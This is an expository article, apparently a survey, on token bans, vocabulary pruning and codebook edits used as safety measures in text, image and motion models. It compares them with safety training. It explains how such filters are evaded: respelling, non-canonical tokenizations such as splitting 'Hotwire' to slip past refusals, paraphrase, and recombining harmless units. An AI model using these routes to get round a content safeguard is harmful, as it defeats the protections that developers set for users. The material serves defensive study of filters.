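# Safety edits to tokenizers, vocabularies and codebooks in text, image and audio models

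## How models turn text, images and sound into tokens, and where a safety edit can act

Many generative models represent their inputs and outputs with a fixed set of discrete units. In a language model, these units are called tokens, and each is a word, part of a word, punctuation mark or single byte. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Models of images, human motion or speech often use a codebook instead, which is a finite list of vectors that each represent a recurring piece of an image, movement or sound. In these models, a token is a vector's position in the list.

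Everything that enters or leaves such a model goes through this set, so developers can try to make the model safer by editing the set alone. They ban tokens, delete vocabulary entries, swap codebook vectors, or change the program that turns text into tokens. All of these are interface edits. The more common approach is weight-level alignment, safety training that changes the model's parameters. An interface edit usually takes little work, and it is easy to see exactly what it does. Whether it keeps anyone from getting the content depends largely on how many other ways the model has to write the same thing.

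### From a sentence to the next token

The tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens and back, gets its vocabulary from a sample of text before the model's training begins. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to split words. BPE starts from single characters, counts each pair of adjacent symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its target size. From a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it learns symbols including "low" and a word-final "er". The tokenizer can then write "lower", which is not in the dictionary, as "low" plus "er". Current versions mostly start from the 256 possible bytes instead of characters. They also split the text at whitespace first so that no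 merge joins two words, as *SuperBPE* (2025) explains.

Take the words "Once upon a". The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cuts them into "Once", " upon" and " a", with the space belonging to the token that follows it, and replaces each token with a number, its ID. Each ID selects one row of the embedding table, which holds one learned vector per vocabulary entry. These tables are large. In Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the table has 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers, about 1.27 billion parameters in all, according to Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*. The vectors then go through the model's 64 layers, which combine information from the different positions. At the end a second matrix of the same size turns the last vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

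p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j

Suppose only three tokens have any real chance of following "Once upon a". Their logits are 5 for " time", 3 for " midnight" and 2 for " hill", which give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The software draws one of the tokens according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to choose the next one.

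Banning " time" pushes its logit so low that its exponential is practically zero. The probability of " midnight" then rises to 73% and that of " hill" to 27%. The layers compute the same thing as before, and the ban only divides the probability of " time" among the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. So whatever in the network made a fairy-tale opening likely is still there, and it still raises the probability of permitted tokens that fit one.

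### One word, many token sequences

The ban in this example does not cover every form of the word "time". According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation*, the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tokenizer gives the word ID 892 with a leading space and ID 1712 without one. The two IDs select unrelated rows of the embedding table. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, give the example of "to be or not to be", where the same tokenizer uses two different tokens for "to". With capitalization, a word can have six entries: lower case, title case and upper case, each with and without the space. This tokenizer stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words as single tokens, in 4.2 forms each on average, and 771 of them have all six.

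Some forms of the same word share no tokens. Land and Meister counted 5,178 words that are a single token with a leading space and two or more tokens without it, or the reverse. If plurals count as well, around 40% of the entries in large models' vocabularies are near duplicates, according to *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024).

Even if a developer finds and bans every one of these forms, the model can still spell the word. A byte-level vocabulary keeps a token for each of the 256 bytes, and these tokens can encode any string. Tokenizers that build their merges from characters often have a similar device, byte fallback, for characters missing from the vocabulary. The tokens needed for spelling do not seem to be poorly trained, even though ordinary English hardly needs this route. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*,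 checked this for Qwen3.8 on 540 MB of public text. The bytes that appear only when the tokenizer has to break up a character outside the basic English set made up 0.003% of tokens in Russian, 0.44% in Chinese web text and 45% in Amharic. If Qwen3.8 trained on as much text as its predecessor did, the typical byte of this kind appeared roughly 700 million times in its training. The tokens for plain English letters and digits are more frequent still. These counts do not prove that a model will spell a banned word without being prompted to.

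Among all the ways to write a text in tokens, the tokenizer always produces the same one, the canonical tokenization. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, describe the tokenizer as a pair of functions, an encoder from text to tokens and a decoder back, such that decoding an encoded text returns the original. The reverse does not hold. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "the" as the single ID 1169, yet the pairs 400, 68 ("th" and "e") and 83, 258 ("t" and "he") decode to the same three letters. Even "Hello, world" has hundreds of encodings, and *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number grows exponentially with the length of the text. The probability that a model writes a given string x is therefore a sum:

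P(x) = Σ P(t), over all token sequences t that decode to x

Training text contains only canonical token sequences, but softmax gives every sequence a nonzero probability. Banning a token sets the probability of every sequence that contains it to zero. The other sequences remain possible and tend to become more likely, because the banned token's probability is redistributed among the remaining tokens.

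### Codebooks and the nearest entry

Pictures, movements and sounds do not come in letters, so a model has to learn its alphabet. The standard design is the VQ-VAE of van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. An encoder network compresses the input into a grid or series of continuous vectors. Vector quantization then replaces each vector z with the nearest entry of the codebook e(1), …, e(K):

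k = argmin over j of ‖z − e(j)‖

The index k is the token. A decoder network receives the entry e(k) in place of z and rebuilds the image or sound from it. Here is a codebook with four entries in two dimensions, and an encoder output z = (3, 1.5):

| Entry | Vector | Distance from z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 3.35 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 1.80 |
| 3 | (0, 4) | 3.91 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | 2.69 |

Entry 2 is nearest to (3, 1.5), so the token is 2 and the decoder receives (4, 0). The difference between the two vectors is permanently lost. If a developer deletes entry 2, the same input maps to entry 4. If the developer instead keeps index 2 but replaces its vector with entry 1's, the decoder will use (0, 0) whenever a generator outputs token 2.

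To produce new images or sounds, developers train another model to predict the tokens one after another, much as a language model does, and pass its output to the decoder. The effect of an edit depends largely on what a single codebook entry means. The overview *Generative Models* (2026) explains that training pulls each entry toward the middle of a cluster of encoder outputs. Nothing in that process makes a cluster match a category that people care about, such as violence.

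### Where an edit can act

There are five places along this path where developers can intervene without retraining the model.

- The input text. A filter can reject or rewrite a prompt before the tokenizer runs.
- Token identifiers. Software between the tokenizer and the model can refuse certain IDs, which is one way to stop user text from producing control tokens (reserved tokens that mark structure, such as the start of a user's turn). It can also pass on a different token sequence for the same text.
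- Vocabulary entries. Vocabulary pruning deletes tokens from the tokenizer and sometimes their rows from the model file. The tokenizer then has to write the affected words in smaller pieces.
- Codebook entries. De Matteis, Migliarini and colleagues (2025), in *Human Motion Unlearning*, overwrite the entries that turn up much more often in violent movements than in harmless ones.
- Output logits. A fixed number added to a token's logit, a logit bias, makes the token more or less likely, and a sufficiently negative one amounts to a ban.

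A logit ban stops the model from generating a token but still lets it read that token in a prompt, whereas pruning affects both reading and generation.

Weight-level alignment instead adjusts the model's parameters. Developers collect prompts together with the responses they want, such as a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent, and train the model step by step to make those responses more probable. Other methods use pairs of better and worse answers. The training changes how the model computes logits but leaves every token available. Developers hope the model will also refuse dangerous requests worded differently from those in the training data. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) cites earlier findings that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's internal activations, and that safety training acts mainly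 on the first few tokens of a response. Such training can therefore cover wordings that nobody listed, which a token ban cannot do, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse any of them.

### Removing a name and removing the room

A token chosen from N possibilities has a capacity of log2 N bits, the most information it can carry. A sequence of L tokens can carry at most L × log2 N bits. A token reaches its capacity only if all N choices are equally likely. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) uses the same quantity as the loss per token of an untrained model, which spreads its probability evenly across the N choices.

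Deleting vocabulary entries reduces the capacity of each token only slightly, because capacity is the logarithm of vocabulary size. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,019 vocabulary entries for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, which gives a capacity of 17.6 bits per token. Deleting a thousand entries lowers that by 0.007 bits, and deleting half the vocabulary lowers it by one bit. Such an edit removes a short, convenient way to write something but leaves almost all the capacity to encode the same thing in other tokens.

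Zhang and colleagues cut a vocabulary about as far as it can go, for reasons unrelated to safety. They reduced that of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384, made up of the 256 bytes, a few dozen special tokens and some placeholders. Capacity per token fell from 17.9 to 8.6 bits. But an average English token had covered more than four bytes, so a passage now took more than four times as many tokens, and its total capacity rose. Directly after the cut, the model predicted English badly, at 4.43 bits per byte of text (lower is better). A hundred steps of further training brought that down to 0.58. After the full course of 179 hours on eight GPUs, the difference from the original model was within statistical error on tests including MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, though the new model lost 4 to 6 points on a few others. A developer who prunes a vocabulary without retraining does leave the model weaker.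 But in this case, although almost every word had lost its token, most of what the model could do with words survived in layers that the cut had not touched.

If a model uses a fixed number of tokens per input, that number can be set too low for the tokens to carry fine detail. Van den Oord and colleagues encoded images of 128 by 128 pixels as 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 512 entries. At 9 bits per token, each image took 9,216 bits, about 1/43 of its original size, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurred. They then compressed frames from a video game into three tokens, or 27 bits. These can distinguish only about 134 million cases, so no choice of tokens could bring back the exact frame. The reconstructions largely kept the layout of the room and the nearby walls, but the decoder supplied the textures.

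A small codebook offers limited protection because the decoder can fill in plausible detail from its training. Restricting the codebook's size works well for removing something specific, such as the exact pixels of one picture, but much less reliably for removing a general kind of content. The formula also doesn't show which information will be lost. The encoder learns what to keep during training, and harmless detail competes for the same bits.

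### Three tests

Three tests apply to every edit in the cases that follow, and to weight-level alignment as well.

Recombination means building forbidden content out of permitted units. In text, this can be as simple as spelling out a forbidden word. In motion, De Matteis and colleagues observed that a model can produce a punch from a prompt about a man who pulls his arm back and swings it forward, two movements that are harmless separately. An edit withstands recombination if the remaining units cannot form the forbidden content or, by a weaker standard, if the model does not produce it when someone tries to elicit it. Experiments can usually check only the weaker standard.

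A paraphrase expresses the same content in words that no ban covers. In a harmless example from OpenAI's help page on logit bias, a model with "pot" banned may continue a sentence about making soup with "saucepan". Paraphrase can evade any edit that works from a list, because it changes the listed forms while keeping their meaning.

An adversarial token sequence is an unusual sequence that someone chooses to make a model behave against its training. It may be apparent nonsense added after a request, or the request itself in a non-canonical tokenization, such as "Hotwire" split into "H", "ot", "w" and "ire". Weight-level alignment is the most vulnerable to these sequences because the model learned its refusals from canonically tokenized text. A ban on output tokens works however the prompt is tokenized, because it acts after the model has read the prompt, but an attacker can still ask the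 model for a different spelling.

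## Banning words while a language model writes

Developers can switch a token ban on or off from one request to the next, and OpenAI has offered the setting in its API since the early months of GPT-3. Bans take little effort to try, so researchers and companies have tested them on swear words, words that players of a game dislike, and clichés. The results vary widely, partly because the bans handle words of several tokens differently and partly because the studies defined success differently.

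### From a small bias to a ban

Because softmax takes exponentials, a logit bias of b(i) multiplies the weight of token i by e^b(i), and the new probabilities are

p′(i) = p(i) × e^b(i) / Σ p(j) × e^b(j), with the sum running over all tokens j

OpenAI accepts biases from −100 to 100 on the models that support the setting. A bias of −1 makes a token 2.7 times less likely relative to each of the others. A bias of −100 multiplies that relative likelihood by about 4 × 10^−44, which in practice bans the token.

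*Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* is an early account of the technique by Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose stories GPT-3 wrote. Latitude asked GPT-3 for the capital of France and printed the five most likely next tokens. In the table, the column without a bias shows Latitude's measurements as percentages, and the other columns are calculated from the formula.

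| Next token | No bias | −1 on " Paris" | −10 on " Paris" | −10 on " Paris" and " par" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | 41.3% | 20.6% | 0.003% | 0.004% |
| " par" | 13.1% | 17.7% | 22.3% | 0.001% |
| " France" | 1.9% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| " The" | 1.9% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| " fr" | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| All others together | 40.0% | 54.2% | 68.2% | 87.7% |

The bias of −10 on " Paris" multiplies its probability of 0.413 by 0.000045, reducing it to almost zero. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.587, and dividing each of them by 0.587 makes them add up to one again. This raises the probability of " par" from 0.131 to 0.223.

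Latitude ran the model at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always picks the most likely token. With a bias of −1 on " Paris", the answer was still " Paris", just ahead of " par". With a bias of −10, the answer lost only its capital letter and became " paris", which GPT-3 writes as " par" followed by "is". When Latitude also put a bias of −10 on " par", GPT-3 stopped naming the city and wrote that France is a country. It gave this poor answer because the bans had removed the two most likely ways to begin a good one.

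Latitude used the same method to let players ban words from their stories. One such word was "suddenly", which some players disliked because it tended to come just before their character's death. The software searched GPT-3's vocabulary for single-token forms of the word, ignoring case, and gave a bias of −100 to each of the three it found: " suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly". The lower-case form without a leading space had no token of its own. In such cases the software lowered the probability of the form's first token, and Latitude acknowledged that this could block acceptable but rare words.

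Each request could also bias at most 300 tokens, enough for a hundred words at three tokens a word. Latitude kept separate lists for its safe modes, banned some tokens in every mode, and described logit bias as only one part of how it controlled the model. Banning a word may also fail to remove what people object to. A player who bans "suddenly" wants fewer sudden deaths, but the model can still write them without that word.

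### Words made of several tokens

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with banning a word's first piece. Suppose a tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic". A fixed bias applies to tokens rather than words, so a developer who wants to ban "catatonic" has to choose which piece to ban. Banning "cat" also bans every other word that the tokenizer starts with "cat". Banning "atonic" does less damage, but many words end in pieces as common as "is" or "ing", and banning those would severely limit what the model can write.

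A filter that keeps track of context avoids this. It stores "catatonic" as the sequence "cat", "atonic". When the model writes "cat", the filter sets the logit of "atonic" to minus infinity for the next step only. The model can still write about cats, and can use "atonic" after any other token. A fixed table of biases can't do this, because the set of banned tokens can change after each token the model writes. For long lists, programmers store the banned words as a tree in which words that start with the same tokens share a branch.

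Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, compared two ways of banning words in English-to-Czech translation. A model translated each sentence freely, then translated it again with every content word of the first translation banned. The software kept several candidate translations at once. One version dropped a candidate as soon as it contained any piece of a banned word, and translation quality on COMET, an automatic measure, fell from 0.60 to −0.34. The other version waited until the candidate contained a complete banned word, and quality fell to 0.06.

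Both results are very poor, but the test was severe, since it left the model hardly any of the words it would have chosen. A milder penalty did not reduce quality. When the researchers subtracted 0.2 from the score of any token that would complete a banned word, COMET rose slightly, to 0.61, though 89% of the banned words still appeared. Larger penalties removed more of the banned words but also lowered quality. At a penalty of 3, COMET was 0.39 and 30% of the banned words still appeared.

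### How models slip round a ban

Even the strictest filters in this experiment left 7% to 9% of the banned words in the translations. The count ignored capitalization, so some of these were probably the same words capitalized differently. Others were probably the same letters split into different tokens. For example, Jon and colleagues banned the Czech word "útvarového", which their tokenizer splits into "útvar" and "ového". The model wrote it again with an opening quotation mark directly in front. With the mark there, the tokenizer splits the word into "ú", "t", "var" and "ového", so the banned sequence never occurred.

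That example comes from a model that the researchers had trained to obey bans. It received the banned words as a list after the English sentence, and its training data contained many such lists, so this was a change to the weights and not a filter on the logits. On a standard set of news texts, only 9% of the banned words appeared as spelled. When the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form and counted again, the figure rose to 34%, because a quarter of all the banned words had appeared with a different ending. In one sentence with eight banned words, four appeared in another inflection and a fifth in a variant spelling, "diskuzi" for "diskusi".

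The training may have encouraged the model to change a banned word's ending rather than avoid the word. To make the lists of banned words, the researchers took words that an earlier model had used and the human translator had not. A human translation often contains the same word with another ending, so the model probably saw many examples in which changing the ending was the right response to a ban. When the researchers trained on word stems instead, the share of banned words that returned in another form fell from 25% to 17%, but the share that appeared exactly as spelled rose to 22%, and translation quality dropped.

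Czech has far more word endings than English, so an English model would have fewer alternative forms of a banned word, but it could still use plurals, other tenses and synonyms. Translation researchers ban words to produce synonyms. If a model has translated a sentence as "He dodged the ball" and the software bans "dodge", the next attempt may be "He avoided the ball". *ParaBank* (2019) applied required and banned words in this way to hundreds of millions of sentences to build a collection of paraphrases. A developer who bans a word for safety uses the same procedure but wants to suppress the meaning as well. Ordinary language nearly always has another likely way to express that meaning, so the model will usually keep it.

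### A word filter on GPT-2

The best-known test of banning words to prevent harmful text is now mainly of historical interest, but it compared bans directly with further training. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were toxic according to Perspective API, an automatic scorer that estimates the probability that readers would find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make them leave a discussion. For each prompt, a language model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens.

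The main measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. A second measure counts the prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. Both reflect the worst output a user would see in 25 attempts, so they are stricter than an average over all continuations.

The researchers tried five ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. They used its smallest version, with 124 million parameters, for all but one of them.

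- The word filter blocked any token that would complete an entry on a public list of profanity and slurs.
- Vocabulary shifting gave every token in the vocabulary a learned bias, according to how strongly the token was associated with toxic or non-toxic text.
- Further training continued GPT-2's training on about 150,000 documents from the least toxic 2% of a web collection.
- Attribute conditioning trained the model on documents with a label for toxic or non-toxic at the front, and then put the non-toxic label before each prompt.
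- PPLM used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's hidden states, the vectors inside the network, while it was writing.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | At least one toxic continuation, toxic prompts | At least one toxic continuation, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 | 0.75 | 88% | 48% |
| Attribute conditioning | 0.73 | 84% | 44% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.70 | 80% | 39% |
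| Word filter | 0.68 | 81% | 43% |
| Further training | 0.57 | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 49% | 17% |

With every listed word blocked, four out of five toxic prompts still led to a toxic continuation. Further training worked far better, though many toxic continuations remained. Attribute conditioning also changed the weights but did worse than the filter, so the benefit depended on what the model trained on, not on training alone.

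PPLM's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt, for 10,000 prompts. The highest of 10 scores tends to be lower than the highest of 25. If 49% of prompts produce a toxic continuation within 10 continuations, the share within 25 could be anywhere from 49% to 81%, depending on how much the prompts differ. PPLM may therefore have been no better than further training, and at worst only as good as the word filter.

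Vocabulary shifting is a softer version of a ban. It covers the whole vocabulary and needs no list, but it gives each token the same bias wherever it appears. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) criticizes it, like blocklists, for judging tokens without regard to context. In an example from Gehman and colleagues, a model with shifted vocabulary continued a prompt about idiots who "make you rage" with "time for both of them to be stabbed!", using only words that a model also needs for harmless purposes.

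Some software scores the whole text instead. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had a 1.4-billion-parameter model generate up to four continuations and returned the first that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed. On toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.72 to 0.42. This method also changed no weights, and it reduced the scores much more than the word filter had for GPT-2. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that the word filter's weakness is more its fixed list than the fact that it acts on outputs.

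### A word filter on Llama-2

Four years later, a word filter looked much stronger. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, present a method named SASA, which also adds something to the logits but recomputes it at every step. From about two million human-rated comments, the researchers calculated a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in the model's own internal representations. For each candidate token, the software checks on which side of that boundary the text would lie, and how far from it, if the token came next. Tokens that lead away from the toxic side gain probability:

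p = softmax(z + β × m)

Here z is the original logits, m is the distances from the boundary after softmax rescaling, and β is the strength of the adjustment. In one example, SASA raises the probability of "even" from 4% to 99% and cuts that of "and" from 58% to nearly zero. Neither word would appear on a list of banned words, but SASA adjusts their probabilities based on where the sentence is heading.

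In an extra experiment, Ko and colleagues combined SASA with a ban on 403 words. They tested Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters on the hardest prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection, which had led every standard model in the 2020 study to produce toxic text. They measured expected maximum toxicity, which they call average maximum toxicity, again over 25 continuations.

| Setting | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
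|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated Llama-2 | 0.87 | 97% | 5.28 |
| SASA, β = 10 | 0.829 | 94% | 5.72 |
| SASA, β = 10, with word filter | 0.517 | 50% | 14.15 |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.426 | 45% | 7.20 |
| SASA, β = 500, with word filter | 0.178 | 8% | 19.66 |

At full strength, the filter cut toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178. The table has no row for the filter alone, but the weak setting of SASA (β = 10) comes close to one. That setting had little effect by itself, so the filter must account for most of the fall from 0.829 to 0.517. This is a drop of 0.31, compared with 0.07 for GPT-2.

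One reason a similar list did so much more here is that the two studies used different prompts, and profanity is the main kind of toxicity on the hardest ones. Perspective scores each kind separately, and untreated Llama-2 scored 0.93 for profanity, 0.76 for insults, 0.31 for threats and 0.25 for attacks on someone's identity. SASA at full strength brought threats and identity attacks down to about 0.02 but left profanity at 0.38, so most of the remaining toxicity was the kind a list of swear words can remove. Some of the failures that Ko and colleagues print would be harmless except for one curse word. Perspective also changed between 2020 and 2024, as they point out, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable.

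The filter raised the text's perplexity from 7.20 to 19.66. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case the much larger Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters. A perplexity of 7.20 means that the larger model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 7.2 equally likely tokens. Ko and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the text may have become less coherent.

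Part of the rise in perplexity comes from the prompts rather than from worse writing. Many of them stop just where a swear word is the obvious next word, so a filter that forces a different word raises the perplexity measured with the larger model, even if the sentence reads well. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because SASA alone more than halved the profanity score while raising perplexity by only two points. People would have to read the texts to tell bad writing from clean wording that was merely unlikely, and the experiment relied on automatic scores.

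### What a toxicity scorer counts

If Perspective only detected swear words, a word filter would be certain to improve the score, and the experiments would be nearly circular. There is good reason to suspect something similar, because Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors rely too heavily on swear words, slurs and other "bad" words, and their own examples support the warning. One model's continuation contained an insult with all but the first letter replaced by dashes, and it scored 0.08. Another continuation of the same prompt, with the insult written out, scored 0.97. The rest of the text also differs, so the dashes may not explain the entire gap.

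Coded language has a similar effect. According to *Toxic Bias* (2023), earlier researchers substantially lowered the Perspective scores of messages by rewriting them with widely known antisemitic codes. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) lists the texts on which Perspective disagrees most with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. In one, a model continued a pornographic prompt with an invitation to click on a link. The continuation contained no swear words and scored 0.02 on Perspective and 0.97 on Llama Guard. The listed texts were selected as extreme cases, and the two tools look for different things. For example, the list also includes an advertisement for marijuana seeds, which isn't rude.

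Perspective can also score harmless text as toxic. It gives higher scores to text that mentions minorities or uses African American English. Welbl and colleagues noticed another source of error when every continuation is cut off after 20 tokens. The cut can fall inside a harmless word and leave a piece such as "ass" at the end, which the classifier scores as toxic.

Even so, the scores measure more than swearing. In the GPT-2 experiment, the filter blocked the listed words, but toxicity fell only from 0.75 to 0.68. If the scorer had counted only those words, toxicity would have fallen close to zero, unless GPT-2 had often respelled them. Human ratings also agree fairly well with the scores. Gehman and colleagues rated 100 GPT-2 texts by hand and found a correlation of 0.65 with Perspective. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 texts per method, and people mostly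 rated the methods with lower automatic scores as less toxic too.

Once a method had removed most of the toxicity, human raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained, so a further reduction may partly have been a reduction in false alarms. The strongest methods also made the model worse at text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. This makes the drop from 0.426 to 0.178 in the Llama-2 experiment hard to interpret. It certainly means fewer swear words, but it is unclear how much less hostile the text became. Soon nobody will be able to rescore the texts with the same tool, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of Perspective's service.

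### Backtracking

The most careful comparison of bans with training, by Paech and colleagues, avoids this problem because it concerns clichés (which they call "slop"), and software can count those exactly. In 2,000 stories by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, the name Elara appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. The researchers compiled lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 such words and phrases and tried to stop the model from using them.

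Ordinary token bans, with a bias of −100 on the first token of each pattern, failed badly. An automatic judge, GPT-5, rated the stories on grammar, coherence, repetition and overall quality. The untreated model scored 67.8 out of 100. With 8,000 patterns banned, the score fell to 28, and the stories became repetitive, incoherent and full of spelling errors. This is the "catatonic" problem on a large scale, because the thousands of banned first tokens also begin many ordinary words.

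Paech and colleagues' alternative, the Antislop Sampler, waits until a complete pattern is on the page and then goes back.

1. The model writes as usual, and the software keeps a record of each token and of the probabilities at each step.
2. After each new token, the software searches the text for banned patterns.
3. When it finds one, it deletes the text back to the pattern's first token.
4. It lowers that token's probability at that position and draws again.

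The new probability is p × 10^(−10s), where p is the original probability and the ban strength s runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a ban). Another rule, min-p, excludes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If the same token is chosen again despite the penalty, the software keeps it to avoid an endless loop.

Suppose a user requests an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list with s = 0.2. After writing "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. The penalty divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. "Mural" now has about 5% of that probability, so a min-p threshold of 10% would exclude it. "Tapestry" would then be the only candidate left, and the model would write it and continue the essay. Where good alternatives exist, the same penalty would usually be enough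 to replace the word.

The software searches text rather than token IDs, so it finds a banned phrase even when the tokenizer has split it into several tokens. This also closes the gap that the Czech quotation mark had opened. The search ignores case and matches whole words, so a ban on "cat" does not affect "cation". It can also look for sentence patterns. In an experiment with another model, Qwen3-4B, it eliminated constructions of the type "not x, but y". Variant spellings, other inflections and synonyms still get through unless someone adds them to the list.

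The sampler removed every listed pattern, and the quality score rose slightly above that of the untreated model. But it cut the number of tokens produced per second by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. A story that had taken ten seconds would take about half a minute with the shorter list and more than four minutes with the longer one. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst cases, since few users need such long lists, and their software is also less efficient than it could be.

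### Training the same ban into the weights

To avoid the delay, the researchers used the sampler's corrections as training data. Each time the sampler goes back, it produces an example for final-token preference training (FTPO in the paper). Each example contains the text up to that point, the rejected token and several acceptable alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

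Training then changes the weights until the alternatives have higher logits than the rejected token. For an alternative c and the rejected token r, let Δ be the difference between their logits, y(c) − y(r), and let m be the margin by which c should win. The penalty for c is

log(1 + e^(m − Δ))

and it carries a weight that shrinks to zero as Δ approaches m. With a margin of 2, an alternative that is one point behind incurs a penalty of log(1 + e³), or about 3.05. Once it is two points ahead, it no longer affects the training. Two further terms keep the model close to its original state. One lets the logits of the rejected token and the alternatives move freely within a certain range and penalizes them beyond it. The other penalizes any change in the logits of all remaining tokens.

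The researchers compared this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alignment method that changes a model's weights by training it on pairs of better and worse responses. Both methods used the same examples, but DPO could learn from only one alternative at a time.

| Method | Listed patterns removed, at 2,000 / 4,000 / 8,000 | Writing quality, at 2,000 / 4,000 / 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
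| Final-token preference training | 92% / 90% / 83% | 68.9 / 67.3 / 67.5 |
| DPO | 82% / 81% / 81% | 63.0 / 58.2 / 54.6 |
| Antislop Sampler | 100% at every size | slightly above 67.8 |

Final-token training left the model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge almost unchanged, and the trained model runs at full speed. When the researchers switched off the rule that stops training at the margin, 98% of the patterns disappeared, but the quality score fell to 19.6 as the model began to repeat single words. Training a ban into the weights can therefore damage a model as badly as a crude ban on its tokens. Llama-3.3-70B was more fragile than Gemma, so the researchers trained only its output matrix, which removed just 66% of the patterns.

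In this comparison the interface edit suppressed more than training did, whereas further training had clearly beaten the word filter on GPT-2. The results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Gehman and colleagues scored the text for toxicity, whatever words it used. Paech and colleagues counted the listed patterns, which strongly favors a filter that searches for exactly those patterns. That count is fair for clichés, which are defined by their wording, but not for threats or instructions for building a weapon, which remain harmful when reworded.

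New clichés also replace the banned ones. The Antislop software can be set to work in repeated rounds, in which it bans the first list, has the model write again and looks for newly overused phrases. This is reasonable when the worst outcome is a dull story, but with harmful content it would catch each new wording only after the model had produced it.

Paech and colleagues also tested explicit requests for a banned phrase by instructing the model to write a story containing it exactly three times. At s = 0.4, the sampler removed 90% of the patterns from ordinary stories but let them all through on explicit request. The researchers consider this ideal, and it is for a word like "tapestry". A safety measure, however, has to keep blocking a phrase even when a user asks for it. The sampler can do that at s = 1 for the exact patterns on its list, but the researchers left the suppression of toxic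 text to future work. They mention a safety method from Yiming Zhang and colleagues that needs no list. A model learns to write a special reset token when its own text becomes unsafe, and the software then discards the sentence and lets the model try again.

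## Deleting toxic word pieces from a chat model

People who download an open model can avoid a token ban by using software that doesn't apply it. Lu and Lam (2024), in *Toxic Subword Pruning for Dialogue Response Generation on Large Language Models*, propose ToxPrune, a method meant to be harder to undo. It splits a list of offensive words into tokens and removes those tokens from the model, either while it writes or by deleting them from the model file. Lu and Lam expect that nobody could then recover the tokens for malicious purposes, and that even strong prompt attacks could not bring the offensive output back, but they tested neither expectation. Other researchers have deleted and rebuilt vocabularies for reasons unrelated to safety, and their results are relevant to both expectations.

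### From 254 words to 404 tokens

Lu and Lam report using 254 words from a list by Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers. The full list has more than 1,600 profanities and variations of them. The tokenizer of Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, splits the 254 words into 404 tokens. The software bans all 404 at every step while the model writes.

Lu and Lam's equation for this step appears to contain a misprint. It removes the most likely tokens from the toxic list, rather than the reverse, so a program that followed it literally would output only pieces of swear words.

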